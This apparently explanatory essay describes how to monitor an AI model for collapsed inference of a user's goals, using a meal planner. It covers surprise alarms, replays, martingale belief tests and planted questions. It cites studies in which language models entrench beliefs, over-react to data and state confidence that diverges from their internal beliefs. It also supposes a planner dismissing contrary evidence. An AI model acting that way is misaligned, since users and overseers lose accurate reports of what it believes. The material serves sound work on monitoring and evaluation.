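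1. After each sensor reading, average the particles' likelihoods. This estimates how probable the reading was, given everything the robot had observed before.
2. Update a short-term and a long-term running average of that number, each by the rule: new average = old average + α × (latest value − old average). The short-term average has a much larger α.
3. When resampling, replace each particle with a random one with probability max(0, 1 − short-term average ÷ long-term average).

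The first step has to use the likelihoods before rescaling. Rescaled weights always add up to one, so their average stays the same however badly the particles fit.

Suppose all 20 of the meal planner's particles hold the cheap goal, and every menu has one cheap, one quick and one low-salt dinner. A user with the cheap goal picks the cheap dinner 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent, so the average likelihood of that user's choices is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.44. The user then starts picking low-salt dinners, each with a likelihood of 0.2. The table uses α = 0.1 and α = 0.001, which Nav2's *Configuring AMCL*, a manual for robot navigation software, suggests. New particles draw their goals from the prior, and the table ignores their small effect on the averages.

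| Low-salt dinners in a row | Short-term average | Long-term average | Chance of replacing each particle | Chance that low-salt has re-entered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.440 | 0.440 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.440 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.439 | 15% | 46% |
| 5 | 0.342 | 0.439 | 22% | 76% |
| 7 | 0.315 | 0.438 | 28% | 92% |

The delay is deliberate because, as Thrun et al. point out, a reading can be improbable due to sensor noise or because the particles are still spread out early in a run, so one improbable reading shouldn't count for much. In one of their examples, a referee moved a soccer-playing robot. The first marker the robot then detected triggered nothing, and it worked out its location again after detecting several more.

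A planner that responds to suspected collapse by asking the user a question, instead of scattering its particles, can use a simpler alarm. It averages the likelihoods over each block of ten dinners and checks whether the average is 0.28 or less, which means that at most two of the ten were cheap. A user who wants cheap meals sets off the alarm in 1.2 per cent of blocks, or about once in two years of daily dinners. A user who has switched to low-salt meals, and now picks the low-salt dinner 60 per cent of the time, sets it off in 68 per cent of blocks. If the alarm also goes off at three cheap dinners, the detection rate rises to 88 per cent, but there are two false alarms a year.

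Those rates assume that choices are independent. Sensor readings in the drone simulations were not, because an obstacle could block a sensor for several readings in a row. The blocked readings looked like evidence that the drone was lost, so adding random particles without any other safeguard increased its average error on all four test routes, from 12 to 73 cm on one of them. Similarly, when a user's parent visits, several unusual meal choices in a row look like evidence that a meal planner has inferred the wrong goals.

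Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar fixed this by discarding readings that don't match the map as seen from the drone's last estimated position. Errors fell to about 5 cm. In a single simulated kidnapping, the complete system recovered in 2.9 seconds and the standard filter in 16.9. But they acknowledge that if the estimate is badly wrong, the system may discard every reading, which leaves the alarm with no data. A planner that dismissed each low-salt dinner as "probably for a guest" would deprive its own alarm of data in the same way.

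Comparing recent surprise with long-run surprise also fails to detect a goal that was wrong from the start. If the user wants less salt but happens to choose cheap dinners half the time, the average likelihood is 0.40 from the first week onwards, so the two running averages agree. The planner could compare that 0.40 with the 0.44 it should see if "cheap" were right, but it would need about 150 dinners to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. A low estimate of β, as in the robot-arm experiments, is a related warning sign that misses the same kind of error.

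Even in robotics, this monitor is optional. Nav2 sets both values of α to zero by default, so neither average changes and the robot adds no random particles. ROS's *Class ThrunRecoveryProbabilityEstimator*, the documentation for another implementation, recommends resetting the averages after adding random particles "to avoid spiraling off into complete randomness". Without the reset, random particles would lower the short-term average because they fit badly, and the lower average would bring in still more of them.

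### Replaying the evidence

An assistant with an evidence log can infer the goal again and compare the answers. For a particle filter, the obvious method is to rerun it with new random seeds. After one cheap dinner, a filter with 20 particles has lost the low-salt hypothesis in a little under half of runs. The chance that ten reruns all lose it is below one in a thousand, so the reruns will disagree and show that the hypothesis was lost by chance.

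Reruns detect collapse less well later in the log. Suppose the log has five cheap dinners followed by five low-salt ones, and the filter resamples after each. The low-salt hypothesis should then have a weight of about 0.17. But around 98 per cent of reruns lose it during the first five dinners, so there is an 85 per cent chance that all ten reruns agree on "cheap" because they have all lost it.

A replay can run overnight, so it can use thousands of particles instead of 20, and the low-salt hypothesis will then usually survive. The planner can also replay the log in reverse. If the user's goal is fixed, the order of the evidence affects small filters but not exact inference. So if small filters favour "cheap" in one order and "low-salt" in the other, the difference comes from sampling. This test fails if the user's goal changes, because the order of the dinners is then part of the evidence.

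Replays with the same likelihoods can't reveal over-counting, so the planner can repeat the calculation with tempered evidence, raising each likelihood to a power η below 1. At η = 0.2, the five cheap dinners together carry the weight of one. If this raises the probability of low-salt from 0.0008 to 0.045, the planner's confidence depends on treating the dinners as separate decisions, and someone should check whether they were. Detecting a missing goal requires a different model to propose hypotheses from the log, because a replay with the same list can't reveal what the list lacks.

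*Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling* (2026) presents a robot that uses replay routinely. It works out its position from scratch at every step, so it never has to detect that someone has moved it. In one test environment, it recovered its position after all ten moves, in 12.3 seconds on average. Nav2's particle filter recovered after two of the ten, even though the researchers triggered its global search immediately.

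For a chat assistant, the equivalent is to give a fresh model the user's messages without the assistant's replies or saved notes, and compare its reading of the goal with the assistant's current one. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) reports a related comparison on seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models watched 100 flips of a biased coin and predicted the next one, either in a running conversation or from a fresh prompt containing the whole history. The smaller models gave visibly different answers in the two formats. The larger ones were more consistent, but their answers often moved towards 0 or 1 while the exact answer stayed moderate. Agreement between the fresh model and the live assistant is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

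In another of their tests, models inferred which of four types a user belonged to from 50 film ratings, then predicted the user's rating for one more film. Larger models identified the type more accurately but didn't reliably predict the rating better. A surprise alarm based on such predictions could therefore go off even when the model had identified the user's type correctly.

Replaying logs is also limited because the logged data depend on what the original system did. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar ran recorded sensor data from drone flights through four versions of the filter, with five random seeds per flight, but one of those versions had steered each recorded flight. Similarly, a meal planner's log contains only choices from menus that the old planner put together. If that planner stopped offering low-salt dinners in March, a replay can't show whether the user would have picked them in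 April.

### Predictable changes of belief

Some tests need no knowledge of the true goal at all, only a record of how the assistant's beliefs moved. They rest on the martingale property, which says that a Bayesian's expected belief after the next observation equals the current belief:

E[next weight | everything known now] = current weight

The meal planner shows why. It starts with a weight of 0.10 on low-salt. The user picks a cheap dinner with probability 0.44, which lowers the weight to 0.045, or something else with probability 0.56, which raises it to 0.143. The average new weight is 0.44 × 0.045 + 0.56 × 0.143 = 0.10. If the planner could predict that the weight would fall next week, it would already have reason to lower it today. It may be able to predict a large change, but not the direction.

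Augenblick and Rabin (2019) turned this into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. For a belief p in a yes-or-no claim, they define movement as the sum of the squared changes in p, and uncertainty as p × (1 − p). For a Bayesian, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever the evidence. Both come to 0.0023 for the planner's first dinner. Someone's beliefs move too much relative to the fall in uncertainty if they over-react to evidence, and too little if they under-react or cling strongly enough to earlier beliefs.

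The test can't diagnose collapse in one user's planner. Augenblick and Rabin prove that no single run of very small movements is enough to reject rationality, and a collapsed planner's beliefs hardly move. They recommend using the test only on data with a total movement of at least 3. Low-salt begins with an uncertainty of 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09, and a sound planner's expected movement can't exceed that, so reaching 3 would take at least 33 users' histories.

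More seriously, the test misses losses caused by sampling. Unbiased resampling leaves each goal's expected weight unchanged, so the martingale property holds even as random drift turns 20 varied particles into 20 copies of one. It also holds afterwards, when the weights no longer change. The test detects faults in how an assistant weighs evidence, such as over-counting. It also has to follow one fixed claim, such as "in March this user wanted low-salt meals", because in a planner that allows for changing goals, the weights tend to drift back towards the prior even when the planner is working correctly.

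### Entrenchment and over-reaction in language models

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the property to language models' reasoning. They regress each change in belief on the belief before it:

change in belief = M × earlier belief + constant + noise

M measures how much the change in a belief at each step depends on the belief's current level. A Bayesian reasoner has M = 0. A positive M means that high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall, which the researchers call entrenchment. At M = 0.05, a belief of 0.8 gains 0.03 more per step than a belief of 0.2. Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a paper, while another model rated the belief expressed at each step. M was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning. It averaged 0.037 for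 forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions, and on the forecasting questions more entrenched set-ups also made less accurate predictions. The models received no new evidence while reasoning, so the study measures how beliefs change when a model thinks further about the information it already has.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, found the opposite when data did arrive. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose small batches of experiments over ten rounds to find the best protein variant, reaction conditions or similar target, and received the results after each round. A judge model read their reasoning and estimated the probability they assigned to each ingredient being in the best combination. The researchers also inferred the models' beliefs from the experiments they chose.

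On all six datasets in the belief analysis, the models over-reacted to new data and showed no entrenchment. This held whether the prompt named the chemicals, replaced the names with generic labels, or disguised the task completely. Beliefs moved about three times as far on the first update as on later ones, which suggests that the first results replaced most of the models' prior beliefs.

Akke and colleagues also corrected an error in both tests. If a judge happens to rate a belief too high, the next rating will probably be lower, which looks like over-reaction. A simulated agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly scored M = −0.035 when its beliefs were measured with noise. Akke and colleagues instead predicted the change from the rating one step earlier, whose noise is independent. This brought the score to 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The error lowers M, so it can't explain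 the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

The two studies are compatible, since a model may stick to its view while it reasons alone but over-react when it gets a result. For goal inference, over-reaction is more worrying at the start of a conversation, because the first hint could eliminate the alternatives. It should also make a later correction more effective. The chemistry models also tended to choose experiments close to those already in the prompt. The same tendency would hurt a goal-inferring assistant, which would ask about variations on goals the user had already mentioned. However, choosing reagents is very different from inferring a person's goals, so the chemistry findings may not carry over.

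Averages can hide errors that cancel out. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people over-react to weak evidence and under-react to strong evidence. An assistant that read too much into a skipped recipe and too little into "my doctor told me to cut down on salt" could pass a test that averages its errors, so the test should score responses to hints and to explicit statements separately.

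### Asking the assistant how sure it is

All the belief tests need a number for the belief, and a chat assistant's stated confidence is a poor source. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that more than half of the probability judgments it drew from language models were incoherent, meaning that some combination of bets at the model's own odds would guarantee it a loss. In both test environments, after only a few experiments, the models' beliefs were far from those of an exact Bayesian calculation with the same evidence. When the Bayesian program also chose the experiments, it ended up giving the true hypothesis over 30 percentage points more probability than the models did. The earlier figures on confidently wrong assistants also suggest that stated confidence is unreliable.

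A developer with access to a model's internal activity may detect collapse somewhat better. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that beliefs read from the models' internal activity followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the beliefs the models stated, at least in early rounds. Updating got worse as the interaction went on, which is when an assistant would most need monitoring.

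Steady confidence is weak evidence that an assistant has understood the user. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. Its probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled, without any new information. In a long conversation, an assistant's own repeated replies could steady its view of the user in the same way.

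### Corrections, silence and planted questions

A product team can look for collapse in an assistant's behaviour without access to its weights or internal activity. The clearest sign is a user having to make the same correction twice. If a meal-planning assistant acknowledges a request for less salt but its next menu still contains soy sauce, it is probably still acting on its old reading of what the user wants. A program can check for this by comparing the menus before and after the correction, which is more reliable than searching the reply for an apology.

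A falling question rate is ambiguous, because an assistant that has learned its user's goals well also asks fewer questions. It is a warning sign of collapse if the user's corrections hold steady or rise over the same period.

Neither sign covers users who never complain. Some scrape off the sauce without saying so, and others stop using the product. The meal planner's low-salt user accepts 80 per cent of cheap suggestions, so they would look satisfied on a dashboard of acceptance rates. The assistant can avoid this problem by asking a few users at random, however confident it is. If most people answer, a planned question before one dinner in twenty, such as "What matters most to you about this week's meals?", gives an estimate of how often the leading goal is wrong without relying on complaints.

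Planted questions provide much more evidence about a product as a whole than about its planner for any one user. If planners that claim 95 per cent confidence are right only 70 per cent of the time, 200 answers from different users should reveal about 60 errors, compared with the 10 expected at 95 per cent accuracy. A single user would answer only ten planted questions in 200 dinners. With ten answers, a rule that raised the alarm at three or more errors would catch such an overconfident planner only 62 per cent of the time.

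### What a real product can store and show

Most of these checks need a log, but many chat products instead save short notes about the user, which the user can read, edit or delete. Users can catch plainly false notes this way, but they are less likely to notice collapse, because the notes list only the conclusions the assistant kept. "Wants cheap dinners" will look correct to a user who does like to save money, and the notes don't show that the assistant once considered salt and dropped it.

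Such a page would be a better detector if each note showed its source and scope, as HabitusMem's records do, and if the page listed the interpretations the assistant has set aside. A user who sees "set aside: low-salt meals, mentioned in March" could restore it with one click. The developer would also learn from every edit that the assistant was wrong about something, and few other ways of getting that information take as little effort.

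Logs create privacy risks. A record of low-salt dinners could lead someone to suspect a heart condition, and replaying the log may reveal a preference that the user asked the assistant to forget. If the user's goal and the menu stay the same and the choices are independent, the meal planner can limit the risk by keeping only counts of the cheap, quick and low-salt dinners the user has picked. Those counts are enough to recalculate the posterior exactly. But without dates or menus, the planner can't detect that five of the dinners came from one shopping trip. A reasonable compromise is to keep the detailed log on the user's own device for a few months, run the replays there, and send the developer only a score for how much their results differed.

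The share of alarms that are false depends on how common collapse is. If 2 per cent of planners have lost the user's current goal, about half of all alarms are genuine with the stricter ten-dinner alarm, but only a quarter with the looser one. The looser alarm can still be the better choice if it only triggers a question. If a wrong dinner loses the user 10 units and a question loses them 1, asking after a looser alarm prevents an average loss of 2.5 units. The same alarm would be a bad reason to change the menu without asking.

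### A monitoring procedure

For the meal planner, the pieces fit together as follows:

1. **Log the evidence.** For each dinner, store the menu, the choice, the date and anything the user said about it. Keep the planner's conclusions in a separate file.
2. **Record surprise before updating.** Save the probability that the planner gave to the user's choice, along with the number of distinct goals in the sample.
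3. **Check every ten dinners.** Raise an alarm if at most three choices fitted the leading goal, or straight away if the user repeats a correction.
4. **Replay after an alarm.** Infer the goal again with several thousand particles, once with full evidence and once at η = 0.2. Have a fresh model propose extra goals from the user's own words.
5. **Ask if the replay finds a serious alternative.** With 100 units at stake for a low-salt user and a cost of 1 for a question, any weight above 0.01 justifies asking. The question should be open, so that the user can name a goal missing from every list.
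6. **Ask at random as well.** Put the open question before one dinner in twenty, regardless of alarms.
7. **Restart the monitor.** Add the answer to the log, update the goals and reset the running averages.
8. **Compare users once a month.** Check claimed confidence against the random answers, and run the belief-movement test on the pooled histories with the noise correction.

The thresholds come from the invented likelihoods in the meal example. Developers of a real product would have to set their own, which requires cases in which they know the user's goal.

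Simulated users are the easiest source of test data. Developers can give each one a goal and a date on which it changes, then count how many dinners pass before the monitor raises an alarm. The results will make the monitor look better than it is if the simulated users choose exactly as the planner assumes, so some should have habits, shop once a week or cook for guests.

A second source is deliberate sabotage, in which developers run a copy of the planner in the background, where it can't affect anyone's meals, and delete the low-salt hypothesis from it on a known date. The copy continues to receive real choices, so the developers can measure how long each signal takes to respond. Repeating the test with over-counted evidence and with a shortened goal list would show which signals detect which fault.

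The third source is a group of volunteers who write down each week what they want from their meals, in a diary that the assistant can't read. It is the only source that tests the whole procedure. HorizonBench kept 160 people in a study for 13 weeks, so a study like this is practical. If 2 per cent of planners had the wrong goal each week, a study of that size would contain about 42 person-weeks with a wrong goal, many of them from the same few people. That would be enough to show whether the alarm works at all, but too few to compare two good alarms. The diaries would also identify the users who had the wrong dinners for weeks and never complained, and show what share of them the random questions reached.
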